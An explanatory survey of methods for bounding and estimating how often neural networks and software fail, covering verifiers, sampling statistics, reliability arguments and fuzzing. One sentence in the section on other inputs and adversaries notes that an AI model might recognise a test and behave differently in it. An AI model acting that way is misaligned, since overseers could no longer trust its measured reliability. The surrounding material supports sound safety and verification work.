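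Another way to tighten bounds is to do more computation on each one before splitting. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, reports that the usual linear relaxations leave significant gaps for ReLU networks, as do semidefinite relaxations, which take more computation. A known formulation closes the gap but is NP-hard to solve. Rosen uses a more tractable approximation of it, whose bounds are often exact.

### Why refinement converges for networks but not for all software

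We can make the bounds for a feed-forward network on a bounded box of inputs as precise as we like by splitting the problem into enough cases. A ReLU network becomes linear once we fix which neurons are on and which output 0, so with n neurons we get exact bounds by checking at most 2ⁿ cases. For networks with other common activation functions, we can divide the box into smaller boxes instead. The output changes by at most some constant times the change in the input, so the error in the bounds shrinks in proportion to the width of the boxes.

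The maximum output of such a network can therefore be approximated to arbitrary precision, with a known error bound at every stage. However, the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the width of every box multiplies the number of boxes by 32 for a network with five inputs, and by more than 10⁹²⁴ for a small colour picture with 3,072 input values. Good verifiers avoid most of this work by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, but verification is still NP-complete in the worst case.

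No method of refinement can do the same for every program. If one could eventually exclude every value a program cannot output, we could run it alongside a search that eventually finds any value the program does output. Together they would decide, for any program and any value, whether the program ever outputs that value, which Rice's theorem rules out. Static analysers can still prove a great deal about particular programs, but giving them more computing time is not guaranteed to remove a false alarm.

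### What verifiers can handle in practice

The main comparison of neural network verifiers is VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, held in Lisbon. The figures here are for the 2025 edition and come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

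Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, and an extended track had 9. Each benchmark is a set of problems, and each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored 0. The table shows results for the regular track. "Strict" and "lenient" refer to two ways of checking counterexamples.

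| Tool | Properties proved (strict) | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples (strict) | The same (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this approach. SobolBox is unsound because it samples inputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation, so its many wrong answers are not surprising.

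When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to provide a counterexample. Some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it worked on the organisers' own computer, while the lenient rule allowed a discrepancy of up to 10⁻⁶. Switching to the lenient rule turned 433 apparently correct proofs into wrong answers, 382 of them from SobolBox.

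The networks varied widely in size. Those for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have about 13,000 parameters, and tools had 116 seconds for each problem. For image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters, the limit was 100 seconds. The largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems only one pixel could change. A network is generally easier to verify when less of its input can vary, because fewer neurons can switch on or off.

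These results do not measure what share of ordinary verification problems the tools can solve. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks and removed the easiest problems from some of them. The organisers also limited the total time for each benchmark to at most six hours.

Because verifiers are software and may contain bugs, two of the benchmarks used problems with known answers. In one, every problem had a counterexample that was deliberately hard to find, so a tool that reported a proof was probably faulty. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

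### Language models

Verifiers are still far from proving much about large language models. One benchmark in the 2025 competition tested the robustness of two vision transformers, which use the transformer design to classify images. They had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. The benchmark's designers had simplified the models to make them easier to verify, and the models classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

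Another benchmark, safeNLP, does concern chatbots, but it verifies two small filters rather than the chatbot itself. One filter recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the filter classifies. For each sentence that a filter should recognise, the benchmark's designers generated variants with the same meaning, including misspellings and paraphrases. They drew the smallest box around the resulting lists of numbers, and the verifier had to prove that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly.

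Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but many of them do not correspond to any sentence. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The filter has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the much larger language model that produces its input.

Another difficulty is that many properties people care about have no mathematical definition. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur at the University of Pennsylvania, lists this and poor scalability as limits of formal verification. For example, no one has a formula for harmful medical advice. Without a definition, even perfect bounds on a model's output would not settle whether its advice was harmful.

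### Guaranteed bounds on a probability

The same methods can bound how often a network misbehaves when its inputs are random. We divide the inputs into boxes and use a verifier to label each box safe, unsafe or undecided. The probability of safe behaviour is at least the total probability of the safe boxes, and at most 1 minus that of the unsafe ones. The gap between these bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

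For example, suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the output f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is safe if it is at most 0.3. The true probability of a safe output is 0.3.

| Width of the boxes | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Guaranteed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | [0, 0.5] |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 | [0.25, 0.375] |

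Only the boxes that contain 0.3 or −0.3 are undecided, so halving their width halves the gap. Unlike an estimate from sampling, the interval is certain to contain the true probability.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, improve how the boxes are chosen. They run the network on random inputs to estimate where its behaviour changes from safe to unsafe, and place the box edges accordingly. Linear bound propagation then checks each box, so a bad guess slows the computation but cannot make the result wrong. At each stage, they divide the most probable undecided box. They argue that the total probability of the undecided boxes eventually falls below any chosen threshold.

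The experiments, however, stopped once every remaining undecided box was individually improbable, even though the total probability of many such boxes can be significant. For nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the final intervals were between 0.015 and 0.076 wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. An earlier method, ProbStar, gave widths of 0.046 to 0.120. Halving each box along its longest side did not finish within two hours.

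For the network with the narrowest interval, the probability of safe behaviour was between 0.985 and 1, so its failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5 per cent. Proving that it fails less than once in a million times would require reducing the undecided probability to below one in a million. The method did worse on a nine-input controller for landing a rocket, where the intervals were between 0.08 and 0.65 wide, and the widest left the probability of safe behaviour largely unknown.

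### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Dividing the input into boxes becomes impractical when there are many inputs. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) split on neurons instead, so each case consists of the inputs for which certain neurons are on and others are off. Within a case, linear bound propagation bounds the output below and above by linear functions. The probability that the lower function is positive and similar linear conditions hold for the neurons already split gives a lower bound on the case's contribution. The upper function gives an upper bound in the same way. The algorithm adds up these bounds across cases, then splits the case with the largest gap between its two bounds.

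Wang and Tsiotras prove that for ReLU networks this procedure always ends with the right answer. A network has finitely many neurons to split, and once every neuron in a case is fixed, the two linear functions coincide, so the gap is zero.

The table shows the percentage of VNN-COMP problems that three methods solved within two minutes. Each problem is to determine whether a network keeps giving the desired output with a probability of at least 0.95 when normally distributed noise is added to the input. For BaB-prob, the table gives the better result of two versions that choose neurons differently.

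| Benchmark | Number of inputs | No splitting (PROVEN) | Splitting inputs (PV) | Splitting neurons (BaB-prob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 20.0 | 100 | 95.0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2 | 92.5 | 48.4 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 99.8 |
| CORA image classifiers | 784 to 3,072 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 57.0 |

Splitting inputs works better for networks with four or five inputs, and splitting neurons works better for those with 30 or more. Larger networks are still harder to verify. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, BaB-prob solved every problem for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, but only 57 per cent for one with ten layers of 1,024.

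These results are slightly less certain than the proof implies, because Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each case by random sampling. Calculating it exactly was too slow with many inputs. Their answers are therefore statistical guarantees, nearly all with a confidence above 99.99 per cent.

### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every step. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. A neuron may add up thousands of terms, and different computers can add them in different orders and get different results.

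Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that rounding can invalidate a verifier's results. They found inputs that changed a trained network's answer even though a verifier had certified that no such inputs existed. They also constructed networks for which another kind of verifier gave wrong results.

A verifier that allows for rounding in its own calculations can still be wrong about a network running on a real computer. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity point out that such a verifier bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, which may differ from its actual output. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the computer's operations, much as the sum above does. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to attacks using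 such networks. The counterexamples in VNN-COMP that worked on only some computers show that rounding can also matter when nobody is trying to exploit it.

One solution is to leave a margin for rounding error. If rounding can change a network's output by at most r, then proving that the exact output stays more than r below a threshold also proves that the computed output stays below it. Finding a small enough r is difficult because later layers can magnify the rounding errors of earlier ones. Another solution is to verify the exact sequence of rounded operations that a particular computer performs, but the proof may not hold on a different computer. Unless the rounded operations are verified, there is little point in making the bounds more precise than r, because the computed output may differ from the exact output by that much.

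## Estimating the probability of a behaviour by sampling

Guaranteed bounds on how often a large program misbehaves tend to be wide or slow to compute. If a small risk of a wrong result is acceptable, it is simpler to run the program on random inputs and count how often it misbehaves. The number of runs needed does not depend on the program's size.

### How many runs an estimate needs

We want to estimate p, the probability that a run shows the behaviour. To define p, we have to fix a time limit and an *input distribution*, which assigns a probability to each input. The time limit ensures that every run gives a definite yes or no. Without it, p could be a halting probability, which no algorithm can estimate with an error of less than 1/4 for every program.

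Suppose we draw n inputs independently from the distribution and the behaviour occurs in a share p̂ of the runs. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the probability that p̂ is off by ε or more:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

We want this probability to be at most some small number α. The *confidence* is then 1 − α. Setting the right-hand side to at most α and taking logarithms gives

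n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95 per cent, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689, and dividing this by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. The formula does not depend on the program, so the number of runs is the same for ten lines of code and for a network with ten billion parameters, although each run of the network takes longer.

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9999 per cent takes only about four times as many runs, but each further decimal digit of precision takes 100 times as many, because n grows with 1/ε². In principle we can still make the error as small as we like and calculate in advance how many runs that takes. But the error bound is no longer certain. At 95 per cent confidence, up to one experiment in 20 may miss by more than ε, and we cannot tell from the data which ones do.

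### When no failure occurs

Testers of good software often see no failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np = ln 20, or about 3. So after about 3/p runs without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p.

| Result wanted at 95 per cent confidence | Runs |
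|---|---|
| p to within 0.1 | 185 |
| p to within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| p to within 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| p below 0.01, if no run fails | 299 |
| p below 0.001, if no run fails | 2,995 |

The last two results require far fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality does, because the inequality also has to cover values of p near 1/2, where the results of random runs vary the most. But a tester who plans 2,995 runs and sees one failure cannot claim that p is below 0.001. Making that claim with one failure requires about 4,700 runs.

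### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety requirements are far too strict for this method. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has a probability of about 0.1 of such a failure. The requirement formally exempted software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini considered unreasonable when engineers quantify the other risks.

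By the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets this requirement takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or roughly 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 34 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli and also from 1993, examined proposed ways around this. One is a *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as testers fix bugs and uses it to predict the rate after the next fix. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs, with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Even if the curve continued to hold, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. It would take this long because the bugs that often cause failures are found early, leaving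 those that rarely do.

Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But different teams can make similar mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and far more of them failed together than independence would predict. One could instead measure how often versions fail together, but showing that this happens less than once in 10⁹ hours would take as long as before.

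Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior beliefs. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer should put the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). Even a 50% chance of another 10⁹ hours without a failure therefore requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing.

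### What prior evidence can add

Before sampling begins, engineers may already know that a program is simple, that the same team's earlier products worked well, or that a proof rules out certain faults. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps, but argue that it seldom helps enough. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. A proof may contain mistakes, or the formal description it covers may not match the real world.

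Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still stood by this argument but denied having set a numerical limit on what anyone can show. Nuclear protection systems have requirements per demand (each occasion on which the system must act) rather than per hour. The system at the British power station Sizewell B had to fail at most once in 10⁷ demands, which would take about 30 million failure-free tests to demonstrate. Fast computers can simulate very large numbers of demands, but the main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that judges the results is correct. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility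 and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and that merely following a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

Littlewood and Strigini's later article gives more weight to the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, which they call the "probability of perfection". To see why this matters, suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.9 that a program is perfect, and it then passes t₀ hours of testing. A faulty program, whatever its failure rate, has at most a 1/4 chance of surviving t₀ hours and then failing in the next t₀. The probability of a failure in the next t₀ hours is therefore at most 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.9, or less than 3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the observer without an opinion.

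This is a large improvement, but it is not enough for airliners. After 1,000 hours of testing, the same calculation only limits the probability of a failure in the next hour to about 1 in 24,000. The calculation also depends on the figure of 0.9. Eight perfect products out of eight would support that figure, but nobody can confirm that a product is perfect by watching it run.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby use the idea to combine two safety systems. Suppose a complex system A fails on one demand in 10⁴, and a much simpler backup B has a 10⁻³ probability of containing any fault. Both can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B contains a fault. Whether B contains a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so we can multiply the two probabilities, and the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁷. The hard part is justifying the 10⁻³ for B. An assessor is uncertain about both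 probabilities, and these uncertainties may be related, but *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the system's structure still leads to a formula simple enough for any engineer to use.

### Additive error, relative error and exact counting

Sampling takes little computation only when an *additive error* is acceptable. Consider a program whose inputs are 50 bytes long and all equally likely. Running it on 18,445 random inputs is enough to estimate the share that cause a failure to within 0.01. But there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, so the estimated number that cause a failure could be off by up to 2.6 × 10¹¹⁸.

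Finding the exact number is much harder. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting certificates for NP problems, such as counting the inputs that make a program fail within a time limit. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any of these. Counting the failing inputs is at least as hard as searching for one, since an exact count shows whether any exist.

A small *relative error* also takes many runs to achieve when the behaviour is rare. If p is 10⁻⁶, an additive error of 0.01 is too large, because the estimate cannot distinguish one failure in a million runs from one in 200. To estimate a small p to within 10 per cent of its value at 95 per cent confidence, one has to observe the behaviour about 400 times, which takes about 400/p runs, or 400 million when p = 10⁻⁶. Some methods need far fewer runs than plain sampling, but none can be efficient for every program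 unless NP problems are easier than most researchers believe. This is because an estimate with a relative error of 10 per cent must be 0 when there are no bad inputs and above 0 when there is even one, so it would also solve the search problem.

### Approximate model counting

*Approximate model counting* accepts this difficulty and uses a solver. As in bounded model checking, one first translates the time-limited program into a logical formula, in this case one that is true exactly for the bad inputs. The counter then works as follows:

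1. Choose a random subset of the input's bits and require the number of 1s among them to be even, or odd, with equal probability. This removes about half of the bad inputs.
2. Add more such conditions until the solver can list all the bad inputs that remain.
3. Multiply the number remaining by 2 for each condition. If 37 bad inputs remain after 20 conditions, the estimate is 37 × 2²⁰, or about 39 million.
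4. Repeat with new random conditions and take the median of the estimates, which makes a large error unlikely.

With enough repetitions and a suitable cut-off for step 2, the result is within a chosen relative error at a chosen confidence. Unlike sampling, the method does not need more work just because bad inputs are rare. A solver may find a single bad input among 2⁴⁰⁰ immediately, or it may take exponential time, since this kind of search is NP-complete.

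In 2019, Teodora Baluta and colleagues used this method on binarised neural networks, for example to count how many small changes to an input alter a network's answer. The weights and neuron outputs of these networks can each take only two values, so the networks are easy to translate into logical formulas. Ordinary networks do arithmetic on numbers with many bits, which leads to much larger formulas.

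### Statistical model checking and sequential tests

Often we only need to know whether p is below some limit. *Statistical model checking* tests this by simulating the system repeatedly and automatically checking each run against a precise property, such as "the robot reaches the door within 60 seconds without touching a wall".

The number of runs needed to decide whether the failure probability p is below 0.01 grows without limit as p approaches 0.01, so the test needs a tolerance. Suppose we want to accept a system that fails in 1 per cent of runs or fewer, reject one that fails in 2 per cent or more, and be wrong in at most about 5 per cent of cases. If we fix the number of runs in advance, we need more than 1,500.

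A *sequential test* checks after every run whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. It tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be at a failure rate of 2 per cent than at 1 per cent. A failure doubles this ratio, and a success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. The test rejects the system when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

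If no run fails, the test accepts the system after 291 runs. Each failure delays acceptance by about 69 runs, and if the first five runs all fail, the test rejects the system immediately. On average the test takes about 850 runs if the true failure rate is 1 per cent and 680 if it is 2 per cent. A tester who instead recalculates an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval after each run, and stops as soon as it looks favourable, will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled. Wald's limits allow for these repeated checks.

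### RNN-ProVe: sampling a network's memory

For some neural networks, it is not obvious what to sample. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) study recurrent networks that control agents, such as one moving through a grid with obstacles. The network's action depends on its current observation and its hidden state, a list of numbers summarising what has happened so far. They ask what share of the hidden states that could arise in a given situation lead to a bad action, such as a move that ends in a collision. They prove that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard.

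Choosing hidden states uniformly at random gives misleading estimates, because most of them can never arise. The RNN-ProVe method therefore records hidden states while the agent is learning and trains a classifier to recognise which states are feasible. It then generates random states, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and runs the network on them.

The total error has three parts: the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement, and the sampling error in the final estimate. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the last two. Suppose the measured error rate is 1 per cent and we want a total error of at most 5 percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence. If we split the remaining 4 points and the permitted 0.1 per cent risk of failure equally between the other two parts, each needs ln(4000)/(2 × 0.02²), or 10,368 samples.

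The table compares estimates of the share of bad actions. The exact method uses the same kind of classifier but calculates the share without sampling. RNN-ProVe's error bounds are in percentage points and hold with 99 per cent confidence.

| Grid | Exact method | Uniform sampling | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.43% (216 seconds) | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% (1,051 seconds) | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
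| 16 × 16 | No result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 |

Once the classifier was trained, RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds in each case. But for the largest grid, the error bound is more than three times the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 3.4 per cent. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations would require a great many samples. The networks are also tiny, with 4 to 12 numbers in the hidden state.

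The guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the classifier may wrongly reject hidden states associated with kinds of situations the agent never encountered during training. The result also differs from the failure rate in operation, because a feasible state that arises once a year counts as much as one that arises every minute.

### PT-LiRPA: sampling inside a verifier

Sampling can also speed up a verifier. Linear bound propagation needs a range for the input of every neuron, and ranges that are certain to be correct are often much too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes PT-LiRPA, which estimates these ranges by running the network on random inputs from the region, typically 350,000, and taking the lowest and highest values that each neuron receives.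 For a small example network whose output is between −33 and 18.9, ordinary linear bounds are −42 to 24.3, while bounds from sampled ranges are −34.4 to 24.2.

The weaker of the method's two guarantees uses the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule. If thousands of random inputs all stay within a range, very few others are likely to leave it. The resulting bounds hold, with 99 per cent confidence, for a large share of the region, such as 99.9 per cent.

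The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region, but it assumes that the neuron's values follow one of the patterns covered by *extreme value theory*, which describes how the lowest and highest values in large samples behave. Under this assumption, if the lowest few sampled values are close together, the true minimum is probably not much lower. The method therefore widens each range by an amount that depends on the gaps between the most extreme sampled values.

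The next table shows how many problems from past neural network verification competitions the verifier α,β-CROWN proved with guaranteed ranges, and how many it proved with PT-LiRPA's sampled ranges at a confidence of at least 99 per cent.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved with guaranteed ranges | Proved with sampled ranges | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 45 | 42 | 42 | 26 s, then 16 s |
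| Lattice networks | 32 | 15 | 15 | 90 s, then 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with lighting changes | 72 | 69 | 71 | 1,554 s, then 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 15 | 21 | 1,430 s, then 426 s |

In the first two benchmarks, the remaining problems all had counterexamples. In the other two, sampled ranges settled all eight problems that the ordinary verifier could not.

The 99 per cent confidence in these eight results depends on the assumption about extreme values. A network could fail in a region of inputs so small that no sample falls near it, and the gaps between sampled values would then look normal. Marzari and colleagues also derive a bound that assumes only a limit on how fast the neuron's value can change, but they concede that it can be too loose to be useful when there are many inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, a random point has a 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ chance of having every pixel in the tenth of its range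 nearest to the worst case.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, uses sampling to give a guarantee that does cover the worst input, but only for a modified classifier. This classifier adds normally distributed noise to an image many times and returns the original network's most common answer. Moving the image slightly changes the distribution of noisy images only slightly, so an answer with a large majority remains the most common. If the most common answer has a probability of at least q, the modified classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(q), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, if 299 noisy copies all get the same answer, q is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, and noise with σ =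 0.5 gives a distance of 1.16. The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their answers. More noise allows larger distances but makes images harder to classify.

### Consistency in language models

A model can have a high success rate on single runs and still be inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same reasoning but differ in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, these five models averaged only 86 per cent.

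| Model | Right on a single try | Right in all 16 runs for a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 runs right for only about 70 per cent of families (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Repeating a question therefore provides much less information than asking a new one, and a tester who counts repeats as independent samples will be overconfident. The number of families matters most here. With 136 of them, the figure of 92.4 per cent has a margin of error of 4.3 points. Even if a model got every family right, a tester could only conclude that it fails on fewer than about 2 per cent of such families.

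Models can also perform very differently on similar questions. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three questions combined. Testing a single wording would have given the wrong impression of what these models can do.

None of these percentages estimates how often the models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong, so the exam is harder than a random sample of users' requests would be.

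### Other inputs and adversaries

A sampling guarantee applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. Suppose a booking program fails on every booking for 29 February and on no others. If testers choose dates at random, its failure probability is 1 in 1,461, but on a leap day, when most customers want to book for that same day, most bookings may fail. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to predict it at one site from tests at another.

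We can give a partial guarantee if we can bound how much the distribution will change. If no input becomes more than k times as likely as it was in testing, the failure probability is at most k times as high. For the booking program, k would have to be in the hundreds or more. For a chatbot whose users start asking about something new, there may be no bound, because some questions had a probability of zero in testing. The problem is worse for an AI model that can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

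An adversary can choose inputs deliberately instead of at random. Suppose a programmer has hidden a back door in a program, and it opens for only one of the 2⁴⁰⁰ possible 50-byte inputs. A uniformly sampled input has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹ of opening it, so an estimate of zero would be almost perfectly accurate, even though the programmer, who knows the input, can open it every time.

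## Estimating what software tests have not yet found

*Fuzzing* is automated testing with generated inputs. A fuzzer runs a program on up to thousands of random inputs per second and records any that cause a crash or another detectable error. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues report in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, found about 41,000 bugs in more than 650 open-source projects in its first five years. When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, either the program has none left or the fuzzer has not reached them yet. No algorithm can determine, for every program, which is the case, so researchers try to use the tests already run to estimate what remains to be found.

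### Reachable code

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code that it never runs, so testers measure *coverage*, the number of lines, branches or blocks (stretches of code without a branch) that have run on at least one input. To judge how complete the coverage is, they would need to know how much of the code could run on some input.

Liyanage and colleagues point out that knowing this exactly would solve the verification problem. Programmers often write assertions, which state what must be true at a point in a program, such as "the divisor is not 0". One can replace each assertion with a branch that leads to an error line if the statement is false. The program then satisfies all its assertions if and only if no input reaches an error line. Deciding whether a line is reachable is therefore as hard as verifying the program, and no algorithm can do it in general.

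Static analysis, which does not run the program, can estimate how much of its code is reachable, but it makes errors in both directions. In the median of 138 OSS-Fuzz projects, fuzzing had already run more functions than the platform's analyser, Fuzz Introspector, classified as reachable. Yet in most projects, about 30 per cent or more of the functions classified as reachable had never run, although fuzzing had often stopped making progress months earlier. SVF, a more advanced analyser, counted 1,512 reachable blocks in the font library FreeType, but a fuzzer ran 7,204 within a week. Running such an analyser for longer does not correct these errors. Liyanage and colleagues argue that statistical estimates are more promising because they improve as testing continues.

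### Testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) took these statistics from ecology. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest never find every species, but the number of species they have found only once suggests how many they have missed. In Böhme's model, a test input corresponds to an insect, and the program's behaviour on that input determines its species. For example, all inputs that take the same path through the code can count as one species.

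The aim is to estimate the *residual risk*, the probability that the next test input exposes a bug not yet seen. The model does this through two larger quantities that are easier to estimate:

- The *discovery probability* is the probability that the next input does anything new, whether it runs new code or exposes a new bug.
- The *coverage rate* is the average number of new elements that the next input will add, where an element is a piece of code or a bug.

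An input that exposes a new bug always does something new, and an input that does something new adds at least one element. Therefore

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate.

A bug has to count as a new element even if it occurs in code that earlier inputs have run. Otherwise the first inequality could fail.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the standard estimate of the discovery probability while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. They wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a key they had not seen.

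Suppose we have run n inputs, drawn independently from the same input distribution, and each belongs to exactly one species. A species that has occurred exactly once is a *singleton*. If there are f₁ singletons, then any one of f₁ inputs would have been a discovery if it had come last. All orders of the inputs are equally likely, so f₁/n estimates the probability that the last input is a discovery.

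Let pᵢ be the probability of species i. The average number of singletons is the sum of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all species. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that the nth input is new. Input n + 1 is slightly less likely to be new, so f₁/n overestimates its probability of being new, on average by less than 1/n.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the estimate on simulated naval keys. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.401. Of the next 1,000 messages, 412 used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

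Böhme applied the estimate to a fuzzer called AFL while it tested libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimated discovery probability was 447/63,600,000, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, AFL would find a new path about every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred only once, which lowered the estimated rate to a new path about every 15 minutes. AFL's display showed only the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, so a tester relying on it might have thought that progress was speeding up.

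Böhme cites a proof by Herbert Robbins that, when the input distribution is fixed, the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. For 63.6 million inputs, this limits the typical error to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is small in absolute terms but 18 times the estimate. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

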